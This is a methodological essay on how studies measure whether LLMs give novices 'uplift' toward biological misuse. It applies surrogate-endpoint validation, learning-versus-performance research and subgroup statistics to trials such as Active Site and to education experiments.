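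It is hard to test whether a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, uses the usual procedure. Researchers check that the treatment significantly affects both the surrogate and the real outcome, that the two are correlated, and that the effect on the real outcome is no longer significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small trial can pass the last check because it has too little data to show a significant effect. The procedure also requires a treatment that has already changed the real outcome. The Active Site trial of laboratory novices would not meet this requirement, because LLM access had no significant effect on completion.

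Adjusting for the surrogate, like a per-protocol analysis, also gives up some of the protection of random assignment. Novices who reach a certain laboratory step without an LLM may be more talented than those who reach it with one, so a later gap between them could reflect talent. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that, for this kind of reason, Prentice's approach does not support causal claims.

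The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. It also describes an alternative with two requirements: the treatment can affect the real outcome only in people whose surrogate it also affects (causal necessity), and the surrogate predicts the real outcome well in future trials.

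Thomas Fleming and David DeMets listed the ways a surrogate can mislead in a well-known 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. All of them have counterparts in uplift studies:

- The surrogate may not cause the outcome at all. Good test scores may go with good laboratory work because able people do well at both, in which case an LLM that supplies the answers raises the score and nothing else.
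- The outcome may have several causes, of which the treatment changes only one. An LLM might improve a novice's plan but not the novice's hands.
- The treatment may work by a route that the surrogate misses, as when an LLM helps someone persist through repeated failures and the study measures only the quality of a written plan.
- The treatment may have separate effects of its own, as the CAST drugs did. Confident but wrong advice could waste weeks of a novice's time after a promising start.

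### Validation across trials

A single trial can show at most that a surrogate worked for one treatment. Most methods now pool many trials to test whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the real outcome most. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the real outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the real outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

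Bujkiewicz and colleagues rank this trial-level association as the strongest of three levels of evidence. The second is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients, for example when people with lower cholesterol live longer. The weakest is biological plausibility, which is necessary but not sufficient. CAST had evidence at the lower two levels, since extra heartbeats predicted death in individual patients and doctors had a plausible explanation for why suppressing them should help.

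The line also gives a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a worthwhile effect on the real outcome. For instance, a drug might have to lower cholesterol by a certain amount before anyone should expect fewer deaths. Both effects in each trial are estimated from the same patients, so Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend fitting the line with models that allow for error in both estimates and for the correlation between them.

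Some surrogates are well supported by evidence. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* examined 12 candidate surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer, and only one, survival without the disease returning, consistently had high-quality evidence. Its median trial-level R² was 0.92, meaning that treatment effects on the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation between trials in treatment effects on overall survival.

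Many surrogates in regular use have no published check of this kind. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, on 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. It found none for 22 of them. For the other 15, it found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with a clinical outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation or R², only 10 had a high one (a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of at least 0.72). A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be a good one, but the evidence for it is weaker.

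Cancer drugs show a similar pattern. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals involved 37 surrogates. Randomised trials supported 11 of them, observational studies supported 7, clinical opinion supported 12, and 7 came with no evidence.

### The ladder from test questions to real harm

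Misuse studies measure outcomes that can be ranked by how close they are to harm, with the harm itself at the top. The lower-ranked outcomes are cheap and safe to study.

| Rung | Example | Evidence joining it to the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Novices answer biology questions | Separate studies, not trials that measured both |
| Written plan | Participants draft a laboratory protocol | Few laboratory studies, most of them very small |
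| Single benign task | Novices keep human cells alive | One large trial, with few completions |
| Full benign workflow | Novices carry a harmless project from start to finish | Plausibility and expert judgment only |
| Real harm | An attacker causes an outbreak | |

The fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found was mainly on the lowest level of surrogate endpoint. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks on a computer, typically one each. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies with human participants went no further than planning in text or finding information. They describe the previous laboratory studies as short, small (pilots with at most ten people), or both. One of these is *Measuring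 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory study of ChatGPT by Romero-Severson and colleagues.

The Active Site trial falls between a single task and a full workflow, because participants did not need the result of one task to attempt another. Staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so a novice who failed at cloning could still produce a virus.

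Researchers could check whether AI's effect on test answers predicts its effect on laboratory work the way medicine validates surrogates, by running many trials that measure both. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, partly to check whether benchmarks are a good guide in between. The median meta-analysis in the review of FDA surrogates pooled about 18 trials, which would take nine years at that rate. Testing several models in each trial would produce data points faster. But Bujkiewicz and colleagues advise that evidence for a surrogate should be specific to the type of treatment, and it isn't clear that a 2025 chatbot and its successor nine years later would count as the same type.

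No trial can validate the link between a benign workflow and real harm. Each point on the graph would need one group of people with AI and another without it, all trying to cause an outbreak, and a count of how many succeeded. Nobody could ethically run one such trial, let alone 18. Observational evidence can't validate the link either, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to compare the laboratory skills of successful and unsuccessful attackers. The only support left is plausibility, the weakest of the three levels, and experts have to estimate the numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters linked a fivefold uplift to a doubled likelihood of an outbreak, they were in effect guessing the slope of a line without any data points. Researchers in other fields who can't observe the real outcome build an explicit argument connecting test performance to real performance,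 as a later section discusses.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but not at the finish

The Active Site trial allowed a direct comparison of intermediate and final results. Hong and colleagues divided four of the five tasks, all but pipetting, into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm reached each one. The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of the 22. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, which 12 people in the LLM arm and 14 in the internet arm completed. Yet the LLM arm was not ahead on the primary outcome, which was completion of all three core tasks.

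A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. If each were a separate coin toss, chance would produce a lead that large about once in 180,000 tries. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it, and the same 153 people appear in every task. Seven of the steps are also easy, since four only require people to report that they have started a task and three to ask for materials, whether or not they are the right ones. Using a model that allows for the order of the steps within each task, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that LLMs helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is moderate evidence of a benefit.

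The researchers had also named one milestone for each task before the trial. Comparing milestone results with final success across tasks is a rough, small-scale version of validating a surrogate endpoint across trials.

| Task | Milestone, internet and LLM | Ratio | Success, internet and LLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% and 75.3% | 1.17 | 55.3% and 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% and 28.6% | 1.21 | 18.4% and 15.6% | 0.85 |
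| Virus production | 13.2% and 13.0% | 0.99 | 11.8% and 18.2% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% and 18.2% | 1.97 | 6.6% and 10.4% | 1.58 |

The gain at the milestone is a poor guide to the gain in success. In cloning, the LLM arm was ahead at the milestone but behind at the end, while in virus production it was level at the milestone and ahead at the end. With only four data points and wide margins of error, chance could explain the whole pattern. But more data would not fix the virus production milestone, because it wasn't a necessary step towards success. In the LLM arm, 14 people succeeded and only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without it. The milestone required more than 25% of the cells to glow green, a sign that they had taken up the DNA, whereas success depended on how much virus the cells made. After the trial, but before learning which samples came from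 which arm, the researchers also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of what it had been.

### Two readings of the step data

An invented example shows how AI can help at most steps and leave almost no trace in completions. Suppose that a project has five steps and that success at each is independent of the others. An LLM raises the success rate at four of them from 60% to 80%, and the rate at the last one stays at 5%. In arms of 75 people:

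expected completions without the LLM = 75 × 0.6⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.5

expected completions with the LLM = 75 × 0.8⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 1.5

About 10 people in the control arm and 31 in the LLM arm would get through the four easier steps, but only one more person in the LLM arm would finish the whole task. Under the test Hong and colleagues used, even if nobody in the control arm finished, at least five people in the LLM arm would have to finish for the result to be significant. A trial of this size has only about a 1% chance of a significant result, even though the LLM triples the completion rate. Reaching 90% power would take about 1,160 people in each arm.

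On one reading of the Active Site data, LLMs similarly helped novices get further, but the trial was too small and too short to show the benefit in completions. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. The cell culture results, where enough people succeeded for a comparison, are consistent with this. The LLM arm succeeded sooner, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. If a later model also helped novices past the hard step, the earlier gains would lead to more completions. In the example, raising that step's success rate from 5% to 50% would raise the LLM arm's expected completions from 1.5 to about 15.

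The other reading is that the steps are a misleading surrogate, because LLMs helped where help was easy to give and failed at the hardest points. In the example, if bad advice cut success at the hard step from 5% to 1.6%, it would cancel the entire gain from the other four steps. The cloning results fit this reading better. The LLM arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm but was no quicker to request the right ones, and the models often produced wrong DNA sequences. Participants' opinions also support this reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

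We can't tell from the completion data which reading is right, because under either one we would expect only a handful of completions in an arm of this size. The more hopeful account of LLMs probably fits cell culture, and the less hopeful one probably fits cloning. A larger trial could distinguish them by randomly assigning people to start at the hard step, with all earlier steps already done, and recording how many succeed with and without an LLM. This would avoid comparing people who reached the step by their own efforts.

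### What a misleading surrogate costs

In medicine, the most feared result of a misleading surrogate is that doctors prescribe a harmful or useless drug. Sometimes a useful drug fails to move the surrogate, and patients never get it. In misuse assessment, a surrogate that overstates uplift leads developers to restrict a model that scientists could have used safely, while one that understates uplift leads them to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

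The two requirements in the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline help separate these errors. A good result on a low rung is alarming only if it predicts results higher up. The gap between Zhang and colleagues' result and Active Site's suggests that test questions may be weak predictors, at least for novices using 2025 models. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of risk somewhat after seeing the Active Site result. A poor result on a low rung is reassuring only if causal necessity holds, meaning that AI can't help with the real task without also improving the measured one. That was a fair assumption while models did badly on basic biology questions, since a model that gets those wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work. The assumption is much less safe for a narrow measure like the virus milestone. LLMs left that measure unchanged while the success rate rose, though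 the rise may have been due to chance.

How much evidence a developer should want before acting depends on how harmful false reassurance would be compared with a false alarm. If it would be 100 times as harmful, restricting the model is the better choice once the probability of dangerous uplift passes about 1%. If it would be only three times as harmful, the probability has to pass 25%. These ratios are invented, and people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about the right ratio. When the ratio is high, even an unvalidated surrogate can justify precautions, but removing them would require very strong evidence.

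Drug regulators can act on weak surrogates without relying on them permanently. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that the FDA grants full approval on surrogates known to predict benefit and accelerated approval on those "reasonably likely" to do so. Companies that receive accelerated approval must then run confirmatory trials. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the sickle cell drug voxelotor as prominent disputed cases, but patients' later health can at least reveal a mistake.

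METR has proposed a similar approach for AI. Developers would release models based on benchmark results and tighten the safeguards if a later laboratory trial found more uplift than expected. METR limits this to releases that developers can partly reverse, which excludes models whose files anyone can download and keep. There is also no confirmatory trial that measures real attacks. An attack might show that a model was wrongly judged safe, but the opposite mistake could go unnoticed indefinitely, because a year without attacks could mean either that the model is harmless or that the restrictions on a dangerous model are working.

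## Performance with AI and learning that lasts after it is removed

Researchers have to decide whether participants should still have the AI when they are scored. A student who solves equations with a chatbot may be unable to solve similar ones without it. A teacher would consider that a failure, but it may not matter to someone assessing misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm can keep using the chatbot.

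Assisted performance is how well people do a task while they have help. Retention is how much they can still do after time has passed, and transfer is how well they cope with a related task or a different setting. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on memory and movement that show why these outcomes need separate tests. It uses "performance" for the temporary changes a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and "learning" for the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer.

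### Why better practice scores can go with worse learning

A swimmer with an hour to train can practise each of three strokes for 20 minutes, or practise each for ten minutes and then go through all three again. Practising one thing continuously usually brings faster gains during the session, but spacing the practice out usually leads to better retention. One explanation is that a swimmer who repeats a movement straight away doesn't need to recall it, and so gets little practice at the recall that a later test requires. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that cause the most errors in practice often produce the most learning.

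In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) criticised trainers for assuming that whatever speeds up improvement in training must also help in the long term. Bjork (1999) warned that learners make the same mistake about themselves.

Performance can also understate learning. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze for the first ten days made about as many errors during that time as rats that never found any. When the researchers introduced food on day 11, the first group's errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food all along, because they had already been learning the maze.

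A chatbot can reduce the need for recall more than continuous practice does, because a student can copy its answer instead of producing one.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam on very similar ones without laptops, books or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

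The control arm practised with textbooks and class notes. A second arm had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) but had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. It also had the correct solutions.

| Compared with the control arm | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
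| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Most students with GPT Base just asked it for the answer, and it gave the right one only 51% of the time. They still believed they had learned as much as the control arm, and students with GPT Tutor believed they had learned more.

The trial can't show which feature of GPT Tutor prevented the harm, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. Students with GPT Base may have done badly because they skipped the thinking, or because they copied wrong methods. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding an arm with a chatbot that gives full answers and is always right. That chatbot would also be closer to current models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it measured how they performed once they lost the AI, but not what they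 remembered later.

### Gains that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a different result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. One arm could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the other could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a test without AI, and took another about a week later without advance notice.

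On the first test, the AI arm scored 7.2 percentage points above the control arm's 56.3%. On a second test a week later, it scored 3.9 points above the control arm's 50.0%, with a P value of 0.068, just above the conventional 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Measured in standard deviations of the control arm's scores, the gains were 0.28 and 0.21. The gain looks more durable by this measure because scores were less spread out on the second test.

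Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Students in the AI arm were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating is less likely to explain the later result, though that result is less precise.

The AI arm also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on essays written without AI a week later. But the July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reported later gains only in style and relevance, so the essay results are weaker evidence than the test scores.

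Students used the AI differently in the two trials. In the Middlebury chat logs, 56% of the AI arm asked for explanations of concepts and 29% asked for a draft. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of AI users as working with the AI and 9% as having it do the work for them. The students who had the AI do the work wrote higher-rated essays with it but lost the advantage a week later without it. That finding fits the Turkish result, but it rests on very few students, roughly six if the arms were about equal in size.

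### Younger pupils in Brazil and China

In an experiment described by EdexLive (2026), Guilherme Lichand of Stanford University and his colleagues divided Brazilian middle-school students into four groups with different levels of access to an AI tool and gave them two creative tasks. Students who had AI for the first task lost their advantage when the researchers withdrew it. Those who had relied on it more heavily did worse on the second task than students who had never had it. EdexLive gives no sample size or effect sizes, so this is modest support for the Turkish finding, on tasks very different from mathematics.

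*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports much larger losses, based on 30 months of school records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. The study is observational, since pupils chose whether and when to start using AI. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's scores with the change over the same months among pupils who never adopted AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as talent. It doesn't remove the effect of something else that changed when a pupil started using AI. For example, a boy who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot that month, but his marks would have fallen even without the chatbot.

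After six months, students who had adopted AI scored 18% higher on homework and finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly exams. Their entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, although the full drop took about two years to appear. If AI caused these losses, a trial that lasts an afternoon would miss most of them.

The monthly exam loss is 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is about seven times the median effect of 0.10 that Contractor and Reyes cite from 747 education trials. An effect this large is reason to suspect that self-selection accounts for part of it. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who got high marks for homework they finished unusually fast. Users who spent as long on homework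 as non-users lost little.

### What separates helpful use from harmful use

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) covered 52 causal papers on AI in education in Stanford University's November 2026 evidence review, up from 20 in March. They concluded that AI is more likely to help learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has a consistent effect. Many of the papers are preprints, and most of the new ones on students concern higher education. In the US studies where gains lasted, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later, and nobody has yet shown that gains persist for much longer.

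AI can save people effort without harming their learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that AI can improve people's writing skill while reducing their effort. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 199 college students did better on a later test if GPT-5 immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than if it began with encouragement and hints. In another trial, requiring students to attempt a task before they got AI had no significant benefit. People can evidently learn from a good answer if they work out why it is good. The harmful cases mostly involve students who hand in the answer without doing so.

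Students may learn more when they use AI for explanations rather than for finished work, but this is still partly a guess. In most of the evidence, students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students to use the same model either for explanations or for finished work. In a Harvard physics course, students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in class, but the trial did not compare two ways of using the tutor.

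### Which outcome an uplift study should choose

When a novice uses an LLM to break into a practice computer network, all the work happens on a screen and the LLM can stay open throughout, so the study should measure whether the novice gets in with its help. If researchers took the LLM away for the final test, they might find, as in Turkey, that people who had practised with it did worse than those who hadn't. They could then declare a model harmless even though it makes people much more capable while they use it.

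An LLM can explain how to keep human cells alive for two months, but the novice has to handle the cells without contaminating them and notice when they look unhealthy. Some of this happens away from a screen, and the skill takes many attempts to build. The novice may also lose access to the LLM, for instance if the developer notices the conversations and closes the account. The rest of the work then depends on what the novice has already learned.

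Even so, a trial that lasts as long as the real project does not need a separate test of learning if participants can expect to keep their access to AI. Their success with AI at the end reflects how much they learned along the way. The Active Site trial's eight weeks of cell culture come close to that length. A separate test is useful when the study is much shorter than the project, because good work with AI in the first week may be a poor predictor of performance in the sixth month.

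When access is uncertain, researchers need both outcomes. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed if they never have AI, 30% if they have it throughout, and 6% if they lose it halfway. If p is the probability of keeping access, then

success rate among people who start with AI = p × 30% + (1 − p) × 6%

This exceeds 10% whenever p is above one in six. In this invented case, a developer that closed five in six accounts would cancel the average uplift, while one that closed half would leave novices with an 18% chance of success. Nobody can cut off access to a model that anyone can download and keep, so p is close to 1 and assisted performance is almost all that matters.

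### Designs that measure both

The easiest addition to a study is a withdrawal test, in which everyone does a similar task without AI at the end. In an early example, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks on seven consecutive days. Half of them had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and everyone worked without it on the first and last days. A withdrawal test may add only an hour or so of each participant's time, and since participants are already there, few drop out.

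A realistic withdrawal test in a misuse study would remove only the LLM, because someone who loses access to it still has the internet, handwritten notes and perhaps saved conversations. Designers of these studies therefore shouldn't copy the closed-book tests used in schools.

A delayed test measures retention, but participants have to come back. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 205 of the 211 returned. The extra attendance payments came to about $9,200. Barcaui used a longer gap, giving 120 Brazilian undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), on a trial in UK classrooms, recommends giving each student one kind of support throughout and following progress for several months. Students who switch between kinds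 of support can carry what they learned from one into the other.

Losing participants before a follow-up test can be a bigger problem than the expense of running it. If 3% of each arm are missing and the outcome is pass or fail, the difference in pass rates between the arms could fall anywhere in a range six percentage points wide, before any allowance for chance. If 20% are missing, the range is 40 points wide. Counting dropouts as failures, as Active Site did, makes sense when the outcome is finishing a project. It makes less sense for a memory test, since someone who skips it hasn't necessarily forgotten the material.

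Effects that have faded also take larger samples to detect. By the standard approximation, a trial needs about 200 people per arm for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, and about 360 to detect 0.21. An immediate test can also affect the delayed one, because recalling something helps people remember it. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning half of each arm to take only the delayed test, but this leaves fewer people for the immediate comparison.

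Researchers measure transfer by setting a new task that draws on the same skills. Novices who have learned to culture one type of cell might try culturing another, or work out why a sample has died. Most of the extra work is in writing and piloting a second task of known difficulty. Giving the second task in the same session need not cause much extra dropout, though tired participants may do worse.

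The new task can also show whether practice with AI makes people better at using it, if researchers randomly give an LLM to half of those who trained with one and half of those who trained without one. Comparing the two training groups among people who have the LLM would show the value of earlier practice with it, and comparing them among people who don't would show how the training affected what they can do alone. Each comparison would use only half the participants, so the study would need about twice as many people to estimate both as precisely as a single test given to everyone.

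## When to believe that AI helps some people more than others

The Middlebury students who had the AI do their work lost their advantage within a week, but there were only about six of them, which is too few to tell a real difference from luck. Statisticians call a treatment effect heterogeneous when it differs between people or circumstances. An interaction is the difference between a treatment's effects in two groups, and a moderator is the trait that separates the groups. If an LLM raises the success rate by 20 percentage points among people with laboratory experience and by 5 points among people without it, the interaction is 15 points and laboratory experience is the moderator.

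### The answer can depend on the scale

Suppose an LLM raises success from 2% to 4% among untrained people and from 30% to 60% among trained biologists. The risk ratio is 2 in both groups, so the LLM helps both equally on that scale. But the risk difference is 2 percentage points among the untrained people and 30 among the biologists. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines heterogeneity only relative to a chosen scale.

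*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lifestyle programme that cut the rate of new diabetes by a similar proportion in patients at low and high risk. But the programme prevented many more cases per hundred patients at high risk than per hundred at low risk.

Kent and colleagues consider the risk difference the most important scale for treatment decisions. The number of people in each group matters too. If 1,000 untrained people and 20 biologists attempted the task in the invented example, the LLM would add 20 successes among the untrained people and 6 among the biologists.

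### Significant in one group but not in the other

Researchers often mistakenly claim an interaction because an association is statistically significant in one group and not in another. The association can still be nearly the same size in both groups, as it was in the Active Site trial of laboratory novices. Hong and colleagues compared participants' scores on a non-verbal reasoning test with their success at cell culture. For each additional standard deviation in reasoning score, the odds of success were 1.95 times as high in the internet arm (P = 0.020) and 1.84 times as high in the LLM arm (P = 0.075).

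The two odds ratios are nearly the same. The second divided by the first is 0.94, and a direct test of whether they differ gives a P value of 0.90. This gives little reason to conclude that reasoning ability matters less to people with an LLM, though someone who looked only at the odds ratios' separate P values might think so. The ratio of 0.94 also describes how the LLM's effect changes with reasoning ability, since an interaction can be read in either direction.

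An effect is often significant in one subgroup but not the other even when there is no interaction. Suppose a treatment helps everyone equally and a trial has 80% power to detect the effect. If researchers split the participants into two equal groups, each group has only about 51% power, so there is a 50% chance that the effect will be significant in exactly one of them.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

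A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin in people with suspected heart attacks. Its researchers deliberately analysed the results by astrological sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra but substantially beneficial to everyone else (Schandelmaier et al.).

Chance can easily make a treatment seem to help some people more than others. A drug might work equally well for everyone and be tested in a trial so large that the estimated benefit is five times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). If researchers then divide the patients into 12 equal groups, there is still about a 60% chance that the drug will appear harmful in at least one group.

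Doctors have withheld treatment because of a plausible subgroup result. The first large trial of aspirin for people who had had transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain) found that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. The researchers had not predicted this difference, but many doctors withheld aspirin from women with this kind of disease for years. Later studies failed to reproduce the difference.

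### Five questions about a claimed interaction

ICEMAN is a checklist for judging claims like these. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe how they drew on 150 publications and tested drafts on 17 potential users. For a single trial, the checklist has five main questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the interaction? In a trial on septic shock, they expected the drug vasopressin to do best in the more severe cases, but it appeared to do best in the milder ones. That makes the apparent benefit in milder cases harder to believe.
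- Does earlier evidence support it? One trial found that a low-carbohydrate diet beat a low-fat diet only in people who secreted a lot of insulin, and a previous trial had found the same.
- Does a test of the interaction itself make chance an unlikely explanation? The thresholds are P values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005.
- Did the researchers test only a few moderators, or allow for the number they tested?
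- If the moderator is a continuous measure such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

Each question has four possible answers, ranging from definitely less credible to definitely more credible. The user then rates the claim's overall credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. These ratings correspond roughly to probabilities of below 25%, 25% to 50%, 51% to 75% and above 75% that the interaction exists.

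Some interactions are convincing. In a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding accident victims, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% in patients treated within an hour of injury, but appeared to raise them by 44% in those treated after three hours. The P value for the interaction was below 0.0001.

ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary, and Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the experts disagreed about them. They also doubt that anyone will be able to check the ratings properly, because researchers very rarely try to replicate a claimed interaction.

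### Grouping people by predicted risk

A person belongs to many subgroups at once, and analyzing each trait separately can't show what to expect for someone who is, say, old, female and diabetic. Kent and colleagues recommend combining the traits into one prediction, the patient's risk of the outcome. Researchers preferably use a prediction model developed on earlier data. Otherwise they build one from both arms of the trial, without using treatment assignment as a predictor. They then sort patients by predicted risk and compare the arms within each risk group. A model built only from the control arm would fit the quirks of that arm's patients, so it would fit them better than the treated patients and could make the treatment effect appear to vary with risk when it doesn't.

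In RITA-3, a trial of invasive treatment for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), the one-eighth of patients at highest risk had bad outcomes at about eight times the rate of the quarter at lowest risk. Invasive treatment did more good than harm in the high-risk patients but did not benefit the low-risk patients. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* also groups patients by risk in a stroke trial, and notes that patients often have several risk factors at once.

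In an uplift study, the equivalent of baseline risk is a person's predicted chance of success without AI. For the Active Site trial, reasoning scores alone can give a rough estimate of this chance. Suppose an LLM multiplies everyone's odds of success at cell culture by 1.79, the odds ratio between the two arms. The chance of success would rise from about 39% to 54% for someone one standard deviation below average in reasoning, and from about 70% to 81% for someone one standard deviation above. The weaker reasoner gains more percentage points, but the stronger one is still more likely to succeed.

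### Why interactions need so many participants

Suppose that a trial has N participants, half in each arm, and that their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the main effect, which is the average difference between the arms, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the participants into two equal subgroups, such as people with and without laboratory experience. Each subgroup has N/4 people in each arm, so the standard error of the effect within a subgroup is

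√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = √8 × σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between the two subgroup effects. Their errors are independent, so the variances add, and the standard error of the interaction is

√(8σ²/N + 8σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

When a study compares AI's effect in two equally sized subgroups, the difference between those effects (the interaction) has twice the standard error of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect. Detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

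The Active Site trial's designers calculated that they needed about 150 people to detect a 21.6-point rise in completion. Detecting an interaction of the same size, where LLMs add, for example, 32.4 points for half of the participants and 10.8 for the other half, would take about 600 people. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about 2,400 people and, at the trial's cost per participant, about $30 million.

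Unequal subgroups require even larger samples. If the people of interest are a tenth of the sample, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about 11 times as many participants as detecting the main effect, compared with four times when the subgroups are equal in size.

A small trial can also exaggerate a real interaction. If a trial has 80% power for the main effect and the true interaction is half as large as that effect, the interaction will reach significance only about one time in nine. When it does so in the right direction, the estimate will be at least 2.8 times the true size.

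### The Active Site subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues tested for moderators only in the cell culture task, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Their analysis plan listed three of the traits below, but not the number of YouTube searches. They registered the plan after the trial started but before they knew who was in which arm. Each ratio is the factor by which the LLM's odds ratio is multiplied when the trait rises by one standard deviation, so a ratio below 1 means that people with more of the trait gained less from the LLM.

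| Trait | Ratio (95% interval) | P value | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 | Yes |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 | Yes |
| Prior LLM experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 | Yes |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 | No |

None of these tests found a moderator, but they could have detected only a very strong one. Judging by the widths of the intervals, each of the three planned moderators would have had to change the LLM's odds ratio by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.5 per standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. Based on the interval for reasoning, the LLM's odds ratio for someone one standard deviation above average could be anywhere from about a seventh of the odds ratio for someone one standard deviation below average to five times as large.

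The participants were also quite similar in biology experience. On a 30-point scale, 84% scored 10 or less, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people with real training.

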